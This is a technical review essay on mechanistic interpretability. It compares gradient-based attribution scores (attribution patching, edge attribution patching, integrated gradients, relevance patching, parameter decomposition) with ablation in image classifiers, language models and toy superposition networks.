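Most weights in a language model can be removed individually with little effect, but a few cannot. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that deleting one particular weight from a model with billions of them could raise its perplexity by three orders of magnitude and make its answers no better than guesses. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did little harm. The critical weight is in an early layer and produces a very large activation that carries through to later layers.

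Yu and colleagues found such weights without computing derivatives, by running the model once and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of certain layers. Such a weight would also score highly under Wanda, because both the weight and its input are large.

Derivative-based scores could be too low for the critical weight because of saturation. Models like LLaMA rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer. If two activations, (100, 1), are rescaled to length 1, the second becomes about 0.01. Without the 100, it becomes 1, so the removal changes it by 0.99. The first-order estimate of this change is only 0.01, and the second-order term adds another 0.01. Both are small because the 100 accounts for nearly all of the length, so shrinking it slightly barely changes the rescaled values. This example shows that a low derivative score does not guarantee that a weight is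 safe to delete, though it does not prove that gradient times weight gives the critical weight a low score in an actual model.

### Large weights and important weights

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, deleted weights, which they call "weight-level neurons", from trained image classifiers one at a time. They ranked the weights by the effect on accuracy and compared this ranking with the ranking by magnitude. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

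Measurement noise may partly explain the low overlap. Deleting one weight from a large network hardly changes its accuracy, and with 6,000 test images, accuracy can change only in steps of 1/6,000. Many weights must therefore be nearly tied in measured importance. Chen and colleagues consider the overlap most reliable for LeNet-5, the smallest of their three networks.

The next experiment tested sensitivity by adding the same small amount to many weights instead of deleting them. In a chain, sensitivity is highest for the smallest weight. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding a constant to the largest tenth of the weights reduced accuracy by 45.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the smallest tenth and 6.3 for a random tenth. The chain's order, with smaller weights more sensitive, did not appear across the whole network. But each test shifted a tenth of all weights together,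 and large weights may be concentrated in particular layers, so the result doesn't show how weights rank in sensitivity along any single path.

Some results for small weights were reversed on a second dataset, Mini-ImageNet. Subtracting a constant from ResNet-18's weights lowered accuracy by 15.7 points for the largest tenth and by 21.4 points for each of three tenths near the bottom of the size ranking. Chen and colleagues do not treat such effects as established, because the effects appear only for certain datasets and operations and the paper gives no estimate of the variation between runs.

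Finally, Chen and colleagues grouped the weights into tenths by magnitude, deleted one tenth at a time, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. The two ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the largest. Without that tenth, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, although the paper's abstract gives a much smaller loss of 10 to 20%. The lasting damage came from deleting a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top tenth. A good ranking would have to distinguish that band from the many other large weights that the networks can replace, which magnitude does not do. Chen and colleagues did not compute any derivative scores, so the experiment does not show whether gradients would have identified the band.

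### Averaging a weight's gradient over nearby values

The gradient at one point may be misleading, so one alternative is to average it over many points. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez did this for every weight and bias in an image classifier. They drew values from a neighbourhood around each trained weight, computed the gradient at each value for a sample of training images, and averaged the results. They repeated this with neighbourhoods of different radii. They also scored weights by the variance of the gradients and by two measures of how consistent the gradients' directions were.

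They call these averages integrated gradients, but unlike the integrated gradients defined earlier, the averages don't follow a path from a reference value and aren't multiplied by the distance the weight has moved. In a chain, averaging leaves the ranking reversed, because a weight's gradient doesn't depend on its own value. If all the weights vary independently and symmetrically around their trained values, the average gradient for w_j is still g/w_j.

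Payne and colleagues tested the scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. They deleted the same share of the weights and biases in every layer except the last, so they never compared scores across layers. Deleting the weights with the highest average gradients or gradient variances damaged the networks faster than random deletion at all three radii. One of the direction measures picked out important weights at a large radius and unimportant ones at a small radius.

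These tests compare the score only with random deletion, which a useful score should beat easily. They don't show whether the averaging improves on an ordinary gradient, gradient times weight, or even magnitude.

Payne and colleagues also computed the scores from images of a single class and deleted the highest-scoring weights. In the most selective cases, the network's F1 score for that class, which penalises both missed images and false alarms, fell to zero, while its F1 score on the whole dataset stayed at about 0.60. If the overall figure is a plain average over the ten classes, the other nine averaged about 0.67. Using images of one class therefore shifted the highest scores towards weights that mattered more for that class than for the others, although many of the deleted weights probably mattered for other classes too.

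## Gradient estimates checked against ablation in language models

Interpretability researchers usually alter one part of a language model at a time and record how its answer changes, and they rarely want to delete weights permanently. A derivative can estimate each change in advance. Comparing these estimates with the recorded changes provides another check on gradient scores, this time without retraining to confound the results.

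Researchers usually run these tests on activations, not weights. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and updates a vector for each token layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs, which are small fully connected networks, process each token separately. Researchers score the outputs of heads and MLPs, single neurons inside the MLPs, or the connections between these parts.

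### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Activation patching is a form of ablation in which the reference value comes from a second prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt asking which country Barcelona is in and another asking the same about Beijing. To patch a neuron, they run the model on the Barcelona prompt but replace that neuron's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt. The neuron really takes this value on the Beijing prompt, whereas it may never take the value zero. If "Spain" becomes much less likely after the replacement, the neuron matters for this answer.

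Every patch needs its own run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each token position separately. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches together:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store every activation, n′.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and store every activation, n, and the loss L, here the negative log-probability of "Spain".
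3. Run one backward pass from L, which gives the gradient ∂L/∂n for every activation.
4. For each activation, compute (n′ − n)ᵀ ∂L/∂n.

The last step is the first-order term. If the reference were zero and a weight replaced the activation, this term would be the negative of gradient times weight.

This estimate fails for weights in the same ways, because a weight affects the loss only through the activations it feeds. Suppose a weight w multiplies an input x and adds the result to a unit's total z. On a given token, the weight's gradient is x · ∂L/∂z, so if ∂L/∂z is zero, the gradient of every weight that feeds z is also zero. The estimate's success rates carry over less well, because a weight acts on every token of every prompt. Deleting it therefore shifts many activations at once, though often by less than a patch would. Subtracting a whole parameter component can shift them by much more.

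### A saturated softmax

Attention heads use a softmax, which turns a list of scores called logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The head computes its logits by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can attend to. The probabilities determine how much information it takes from each of those tokens.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 0. The head gives the first a probability of 0.99995. Setting the first logit to zero makes the two logits equal, so the probability falls to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. The slope of this probability with respect to the first logit is p₁(1 − p₁), or about 0.000045. Multiplying the slope by the change of 10 gives an estimated drop of 0.00045, which is about 1,100 times too small.

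A less certain head might have logits of 2 and 0. Setting its first logit to zero lowers the probability by 0.38, and the first-order estimate of that drop is 0.21. Ablation ranks the more certain head above this one, but the estimate ranks it far below, so saturation can reverse a ranking as well as shrink the scores.

Adding the second-order term raises the estimate for the certain head to only 0.0027. Integrated gradients recover the whole drop if the steps along the path are small enough. With five steps, at logits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, they give 0.25, half the true value.

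The same numbers apply to the weights that produce the query. If the head has no biases, its logits are proportional to these weights, so setting them all to zero makes both logits zero and lowers the probability by 0.5. The sum of gradient times weight over all the query weights is 0.00045.

Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in practice. In a model with 12 billion weights, they ranked the parts of the attention heads by the true effect of patching them and by the estimated effect. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked very low by the estimate, and patching many of these greatly changed the attention probabilities.

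Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, instead of estimating it linearly. They then multiply the resulting change in the attention probabilities by the gradient of the loss with respect to those probabilities. In the example, the drop of 0.5 enters the calculation exactly, and only the rest of the model is linearized. For all queries and keys together, the extra computation is less than two forward passes.

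### Effects that nearly cancel

An activation can affect the answer directly, by adding to the residual stream (the running total from which the model computes its output), and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. If these effects have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a small error in estimating one can make the estimate of the total effect badly wrong.

Suppose the direct effect on the loss is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If nonlinearities make the gradient overestimate the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

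Kramár and colleagues address this with a procedure called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose that in a model of ten layers, a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the activation's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.001. The sum is divided by nine instead of ten to make up for the zero from the activation's own layer, which gives about 0.11. The closeness to 0.1 is a coincidence of this example, but the activation now ranks high enough for someone to check it.

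To test whether cancellation caused the errors, they divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two show strong cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP*. They tested it on models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion weights. For each method, they checked candidate parts in order of estimated score and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Even without corrections, attribution patching needed clearly fewer passes than the alternatives, such as patching random groups of parts. The corrections generally reduced the number further.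 When the test required finding only 90% of the most important parts, the number of passes fell sharply, so the estimates ranked only a small minority of these parts far too low.

Attribution patching did only slightly worse on two unrelated passages of text than on prompts written to isolate one behaviour. Averaging over many prompt pairs made GradDrop less useful, because the cancellation tends to occur on particular pairs. AtP* did noticeably worse when the experiment was reversed, with activations from the Barcelona prompt patched into a run on the Beijing prompt. Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this.

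These experiments measure how well the estimates rank parts of the model, not how close the estimated effects are in size to the true ones. They ignore parts that score too high, since patching those parts directly quickly exposes the error. The parts tested are small, such as neurons and single heads. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about whole layers, because patching a layer is a larger change and the model is less likely to respond linearly.

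### Parts that back each other up

So far, patching one part at a time has served as the truth that gradients should match. It has a blind spot of its own. Take

f = min(1, a + b)

at a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so the output is 1. Raising or lowering a slightly changes nothing, and neither does setting it to zero, because b alone is enough to keep the output at 1. The same goes for b. Both gradients and both single ablations are zero, yet removing a and b together takes the output from 1 to 0.

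Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give each part half the credit, because the slope for each part is 1 on the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and zero on the second half. This works because a and b move together. If a changes while b stays at 1, the slope is zero along the whole path.

If single ablation is the standard, the scores of one half are errors and the zeros are correct. A method that agrees less closely with single ablation may be a worse approximation, or it may be detecting parts that can compensate for each other.

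Softmax attention produces this kind of redundancy by itself. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with logits 5, 5 and 0, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.997. Setting the first logit to zero lowers the output only to 0.993, because most of the attention moves to the second token, which has the same value. Setting both of the first two logits to zero lowers it to 0.667. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this effect attention self-repair and proves that it makes gradients vanish even for influential attention scores. Its method, GIM, changes the softmax temperature (a number that divides the logits) when computing the gradient, which is meant to approximate the effect of changing several logits together.

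### Edge attribution patching

Researchers also look for circuits, the sets of connections (edges) that carry out a task, because a list of important activations does not show how they connect. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs. An earlier method, ACDC, works through the edges with activation patching and drops those that seem not to matter.

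In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced the patching with its first-order estimate and kept the edges with the highest absolute scores. They compared the resulting circuits with those that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. One task, which most later tests also use, is indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their method, edge attribution patching, recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks and on average.

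The gradient scores were nevertheless poor approximations of the true effects. For a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimated effect of each edge against its true effect. The R² was 0.27, so a straight line explained only about a quarter of the variation. The line's slope was 0.531, which they took as a sign that the estimates were about twice too large. When they gradually moved the activation from its original value to its replacement for the worst outliers, the effect rose steeply and then levelled off, so the gradient at the original value overestimated the full effect. Running ACDC on the edges kept by the gradient ranking gave better circuits than the gradient ranking alone.

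The choice of metric can also make every estimate zero. ACDC's designers recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, as the loss gradient is at a perfect fit. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using other metrics, such as the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

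### Adding gradients along a path

The first-order score is unreliable wherever the gradient is near zero, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by applying integrated gradients to edges. They blend the two prompts' token vectors at the model's input, compute the gradients at several blends, and use the average in place of the single gradient. With the five steps they used, this method, EAP-IG, takes about five times as long as plain edge attribution patching (EAP). It also works with the KL divergence, whose gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

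To judge a circuit, they ran GPT-2 small with every edge outside the circuit patched. A circuit is faithful if the model still does its task. With m for the performance of the circuit, b for that of the whole model and b′ for that of the model on the second prompt,

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

so 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Across six tasks, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP. The difference was about 0.1 on a task about ordering years and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital city. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP found nothing faithful with fewer than 1,000 edges. It had given too low a score to one essential edge, from the input to the first MLP.

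Exact patching still did better on some tasks. On the indirect-object task, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from exact patching quickly rose above 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6.

EAP-IG agreed better than plain EAP with exact patching among the top 50 or so edges, and Hanna and colleagues attribute its more faithful circuits to this. The Pearson correlation between EAP-IG scores and true effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than for plain EAP, but Kendall's τ over all the edges was lower. These results are compatible because Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few edges with large effects, while τ depends mostly on the thousands with very small effects.

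A variant that averages only two gradients, one from each prompt, takes less computation than EAP-IG and nearly matched it, falling behind only on subject–verb agreement. When the first prompt saturates a unit and the second does not, the second gradient provides the slope that the first lacks, but the average can misestimate the size of the effect. In the softmax example, averaging the slopes at logits of 10 and 0 gives an estimated drop of 1.25, while the true drop is 0.5.

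Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging circuits by their overlap with known ones. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the parts in the hand-made circuit for identifying indirect objects had zero faithfulness.

### Results from a common benchmark

Tests on one small model are weak evidence about other models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, a benchmark with four kinds of task and four language models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. For each method, they built circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measured the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, where 0 is a perfect score.

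| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
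| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

All the edge-based gradient scores in the table do far better than random scores. Mueller and colleagues find that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average, but plain EAP performs best on the hard science questions. Node-based scores do badly partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

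Exact patching does slightly better than EAP on GPT-2 but much worse on Qwen-2.5, even though EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. They tried a method that learns which edges to keep by removing many together, but it did not come first either, so interactions between edges may not fully explain the result.

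They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and scored how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the model's other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73 and exact patching 0.28. Noise from too few examples would pull a score towards 0.5, so it cannot easily explain the 0.28.

A method can get a good area score while ordering the top 1% of edges badly, because sizes from 10% to 100% of the edges make up nine tenths of the range. The area score is still good evidence that gradient scores can pick out edges a model needs, but it doesn't show that any single score is accurate. GIM's developers claim the best result on this part of the benchmark, which suggests that allowing for redundancy helps.

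### Changing the backward pass

Other recent methods keep the two forward passes and one backward pass but change what the backward pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of dividing an output among the parts that produced it. Each type of layer gets its own rule:

- GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The rule holds that factor constant. At x = −0.75, GELU returns −0.17 but is almost flat, so the first-order score is nearly zero. Holding the factor at 0.227 gives −0.75 · 0.227 = −0.17, which is exactly the difference from an input of zero.
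- Some layers multiply two signals, and gradient times value counts their product twice, as it did in the two-weight network. The rule halves both scores.
- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. The rule holds the divisor constant.
- Attention heads take a weighted mix of values. The rule holds the attention probabilities constant.

Holding the divisor constant helps when the patched vector has a similar length but a different direction. If normalization scales vectors to length 1 and a patch turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the ordinary first-order estimate is (1, 1), while a constant divisor gives the correct (0, 1). But a constant divisor does not help with the earlier example of (100, 1). Removing the 100 should change the rescaled second entry, and a constant divisor leaves it unchanged.

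Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gradient estimates and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. Relevance patching correlated better with the true effects across the models, with the largest gains for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation was 0.006 with gradients and 0.956 with relevance patching. Plain gradients can therefore do very badly on large parts of a model, even when a single backward pass provides the information needed for a good estimate.

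The experiment does not settle the saturated softmax problem. The attention rule holds the probabilities constant, so it assigns no credit to a query or key for changing them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored attention outputs, not queries and keys.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network rather than to curvature at the patched part. They keep the ordinary gradient and add a second-order correction. The correction needs the product of the Hessian and the change in activation, which one extra backward pass can compute without building the whole Hessian. They also provide a score that flags unreliable estimates. A second-order correction works best when curvature is moderate. In the example with logits of 10 and 0, the estimate was still about 180 times too small after adding the second-order term.

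### Do gradients and ablation agree in practice?

In a forum discussion about splitting networks into components, a critic asked whether gradient attributions match the effect of switching a component off. One researcher replied that the two are almost identical in practice, especially with integrated gradients, and that this is why people use edge attribution patching instead of ACDC. The researcher pointed to a comparison on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and reported seeing similar results in transformers.

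The critic would accept integrated gradients but not plain ones, because the gradient through a saturated softmax is close to zero. The critic thought that saturated parts of a network do what it has learned to do reliably, so they are probably among its most important parts, and a method that ignores them ranks them too low. The critic did not know how often this problem arises in modern language models. Another participant thought that gradients worked well on the simple tasks people had tried, and that interpreting the scores was the harder problem.

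Results from Mamba cannot settle the question about attention, because Mamba has no softmax attention to saturate. Kramár and colleagues' results for queries and keys show that the problem does arise in transformers. The critic's point also resembles what Mozer and Smolensky saw in 1988, when the unit for a well-learned rule scored below the unit for a single exception. However, a saturated head is not necessarily important, since it can attend to one token with near certainty and still contribute nothing to the answer. The corrected estimate for queries and keys therefore also includes the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention probabilities.

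"Almost identical" is too strong as a general claim, given an R² of 0.27 in one model and a correlation of 0.006 for the MLPs of another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also reports a statistically insignificant Pearson correlation of 0.089 between attribution patching and activation patching in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. For changes to directions in the instructions, the gradient estimate predicted a positive effect, the largest for any kind of change, but exact patching gave a negative one. For the other changes, the estimates tracked the true effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones.

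According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers commonly rank edges by gradient-based attribution scores and then confirm the top ones by patching or ablation. Confirming only the top edges removes those that scored too high but cannot find important ones that scored too low. To check for missed activations, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the activations and compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given activation with that of the subsets that don't. From the differences, they calculate an upper limit on the effect of any activation that the ranking missed. This limit applies only to single activations. In their tests, each subset included a given activation with a probability of only 1% or 3%, so two activations that back each other up would rarely be patched together.

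## Toy networks whose mechanisms are known

When gradients and ablation disagree about a language model, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows the model's true mechanisms. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a very small network on a task made up of separate subtasks. They know in advance roughly which mechanisms a method should find, and can measure how closely its results match.

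Such tests require a method to go beyond ranking weights and identify which ones work together, even when several mechanisms use the same weights. Parameter components allow this sharing because they add up to the network's weights, so a weight of 0.7 can get 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another.

### The toy models

The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes five inputs, compresses them into two hidden numbers and tries to reproduce the original five:

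output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table with two rows and five columns, one for each input, and b is a list of biases. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It works here because each input is zero 95% of the time, so two or more are nonzero in only about 2% of examples. After training, the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose each column has a squared length of 1.45 and each bias is −0.45. If the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the first output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The two neighbouring columns are at 72 degrees to the first, so their outputs before the ReLU are 0.448 − 0.45, just below zero. The other two are further below zero. The ReLU sets all four to zero, so the output matches the input.

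Setting the other four columns to zero would not have changed this result. The natural mechanism for each input is therefore a copy of W in which every column but one is zero, and the five copies add up to W. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, cannot find these five mechanisms. These methods give at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

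Braun and colleagues also built a network that has to compute functions as well as store numbers. It takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each zero 99% of the time, and should return x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs to 1,000 numbers. A direct path from these numbers to the output supplies x, so the hidden neurons only have to compute the ReLUs. There are 100 ReLUs but only 50 hidden neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation.

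In the trained network, each function uses several neurons and each neuron contributes to several functions. This solution has a lower loss than giving one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignoring the other 50, but an input of 1 still gives about 1.6 instead of 2. The expected mechanisms are 100 components, one for each function. A second version splits the 50 neurons into two successive layers of 25, so a component has to span both layers to capture a whole function.

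### Scoring components with gradients

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, starts from random components and trains them by gradient descent to meet three conditions, each with its own loss:

- *Faithfulness*: the components must add up to the network's weights. The loss is the squared difference between the weights and the sum.
- *Minimality*: on any one input, a few components must be enough to reproduce the network's output. The loss is the difference between the output of the full network and that of a network built from the selected components alone.
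- *Simplicity*: each component should have a low rank. A matrix of rank 1 reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output, and each further rank adds one more of each.

Without the simplicity condition, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect solution. Braun and colleagues describe another way to satisfy both faithfulness and minimality, using components that need not resemble anything in the original network. All but one of the components are unrelated networks that can each do one of the original network's jobs, and the last equals the original weights minus all the others. These components sum to the original weights, and each input needs only one of them.

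To close the loophole, Braun and colleagues require that one can ablate the unused components in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Nobody could test every combination, so they estimate the effect of removing each component from gradients:

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σ_o ( Σ_j P_c,j · ∂f_o/∂w_j )² )

Here P_c,j is component c's entry for weight j, f_o is output o, and d is the number of outputs. The inner sum is gradient times weight, with the component's entries in place of the full weights. The full formula is the root mean square of this sum over the outputs.

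This score does not reverse the ranking as the raw gradient does. For the two side-by-side chains with a = (2, 2) and b = (0.1, 10), the components (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, 10) score 8 and 2 when both inputs are 1. Their true effects are 4 and 1. Both scores are twice too large because each path multiplies two weights, but their order and ratio are right. When only the first input is on, the scores are 8 and 0.

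For each input, the method keeps the k components with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero and runs the network again. Suppose training has produced the mixed components (2, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 10). With only the first input on, both score 4. Keeping only one of them leaves a zero along the path, so the output is 0 instead of 4 and the minimality loss is large. The correct component for the first path, kept alone, gives 4. The gradients therefore only choose the candidates, and the second run tests whether they are enough.

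Like gradient times weight, these scores don't change when one rescales the network and its components together. The simplicity loss does change, because it penalizes singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches each direction. Braun and colleagues penalize these rather than rank because rank, although it doesn't change under rescaling, is a whole number, which gradient descent cannot minimize.

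### What the gradient-based method found

For the toy model of superposition, Braun and colleagues compared each column of W with the matching column in the most similar component. The cosine similarity averaged 0.998, where 1 means the same direction, and 0.996 in a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions. The component columns were somewhat too short, averaging 0.893 times the length of the matching columns of W in the first model and 0.935 times in the larger one. Braun and colleagues suspect that a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses causes this shrinkage.

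The small version was hard to train reliably. Training worked only after the researchers computed the gradients on the sum of the components instead of on the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere. They put this down to interference between inputs that share only two hidden dimensions.

In the pentagon, interference can distort a gradient score. When the first and third inputs are both 1, their columns partly cancel, so the first and third outputs fall below zero and the ReLU sets them to zero. The second column lies between the two, so the second output rises to about 0.45 even though the second input is 0. The score therefore ranks the second component first, at twice the value of the first and third. The score also doesn't reflect that removing the third component would bring the first output back to 1, because an output that the ReLU has switched off has no gradient.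 Such examples are rare in the training data, but each one causes the wrong component to be trained.

In the compressed-computation network, Braun and colleagues found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons as the original network did for that function. They started with 130 components because some stop being selected during training and never recover.

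They then tested these components by ablation, removing a random half of them on each run. The output hardly changed if they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those as well. This is better evidence than the scores because it measures the effect of removing many components together and does not depend on any gradient. The errors formed two clusters, however, because some components also carried part of a second function, which the network computed less accurately without them.

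Part of this mixing comes from k, the average number of active components allowed per example. Braun and colleagues apply this limit across a whole batch, so one example can use more components than another. Each example has one active input on average, but they set k to 1.28, which allows 2,621 active components for 2,048 examples. The extra active components each hold a fraction of a function. With k at 1, fewer functions were split across components, but more components contained two complete functions. The two-layer network had more mixed components than the one-layer network. When Braun and colleagues restricted each component to rank 1 in every layer, both problems almost disappeared, although they still used gradient scores.

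Results also depended heavily on the weight given to each loss, and finding the right settings often took extensive tuning. In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, who worked on the method, explained that they could search for a value of k that produced the right mechanisms because they already knew what those were, a search that would be impossible with an ordinary network. The toy results therefore show that gradient scores can lead to the right components, but not that anyone could recognize those components without already knowing the mechanisms.

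A hand-coded network was one of the hardest cases for attribution-based decomposition. The network approximates four wavy functions, each with its own switch and its own ten neurons. In a run hand-picked from many, the method found roughly the right four components, but some had nonzero values for weights that are zero in the network, and some of the output weights ended up in the wrong component. Braun and colleagues suggest that the method may work poorly on weights that did not come from training.

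The method's developers name gradient scores as one possible reason for its fragility, and say the scores would fail for the saturated softmax. They suggest replacing the scores with integrated gradients or masks learned during training. Sharkey told AXRP that the developers were not committed to gradients and expected "all sorts of predictable pathologies" from them.

### Testing components by random ablation

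Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient score with a test much closer to the original condition, which was that one can ablate unused components in any combination. They split each weight matrix into rank-1 subcomponents. The number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank, so the method can still handle superposition. Subcomponents that are always active together count as one larger component. Bushnaq and colleagues could see these groups directly in the toy models, but other networks would need a clustering method.

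On each input, every subcomponent has an importance g between 0 and 1, which states how far one can weaken it. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 should tolerate multiplication by any number from 0.3 to 1. During training, the method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

It then runs the weakened network and compares its output with the original network's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can be set anywhere from zero to full strength.

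Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so a tiny neural network predicts it for each subcomponent. Its only input is how strongly the current activations point in the direction that the subcomponent reads. Four losses train the subcomponents and these predictors together:

1. The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
2. The change in output when random multipliers apply to every matrix at once.
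3. The change in output when they apply to one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
4. The sum of the importances, each raised to a power p, which pushes them towards zero.

The last loss keeps the predictors from setting every importance to 1, in which case nothing would ever be weakened. Each importance should stay high only if lowering it would damage the output, so no one has to decide in advance how many subcomponents an input should use.

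Weakening many parts together can expose redundancy that single ablations miss. In the earlier example f = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, both gradients are zero, and removing either a or b alone leaves the output unchanged. If a and b both had an importance of 0, then half of the time their random multipliers would add up to less than 1 and the output would fall. Setting a's importance to 1 prevents this, even with b's at 0. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, a subcomponent can therefore count as important on an input even if removing it alone would not change the output.

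Random weakening also gets around saturation, since some of the draws shrink a head's logits enough to change its attention.

The newer method still uses gradient descent to train the subcomponents and the predictors, which requires the derivative of the output at every step. It takes these derivatives in networks whose parts are at many different strengths, much as integrated gradients do along their path. A score based on a single gradient describes only the original network at full strength. If the newer method works better, that may be evidence against relying on one such gradient, but not against using derivatives in general.

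### Where the newer method did better

On both versions of the toy model of superposition, the average cosine similarity rose to 1.000. The length ratios were 0.993 and 1.010, so almost no shrinkage remained. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the result held across random seeds and took less tuning.

In a harder version, they inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of the network, which passes the hidden numbers on unchanged. Every input goes through this matrix, so it should form a single component that is always active, alongside one component for each input. For the five-input network, the new method found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix, the number a rank-2 matrix requires. The cosine similarities for W were again 1.000, with length ratios of 0.992 in the small version and 1.031 in the large one. Attribution-based decomposition failed to learn the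 right mechanisms here.

Bushnaq and colleagues also extended the compressed-computation task to three layers, with 51 neurons and 102 functions. The older method had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings. The newer one found the expected subcomponents, although results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents also made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not yet know why.

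The two methods gave different results on the one-layer network. Let W_in be the matrix that leads into the 50 neurons and W_out the matrix that leads out of them. Both methods split W_in into 100 parts, one for each function. The older method split W_out the same way, but the newer one found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amount to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say they had been unsure which result to expect, but they now believe the older one was wrong because k was poorly chosen.

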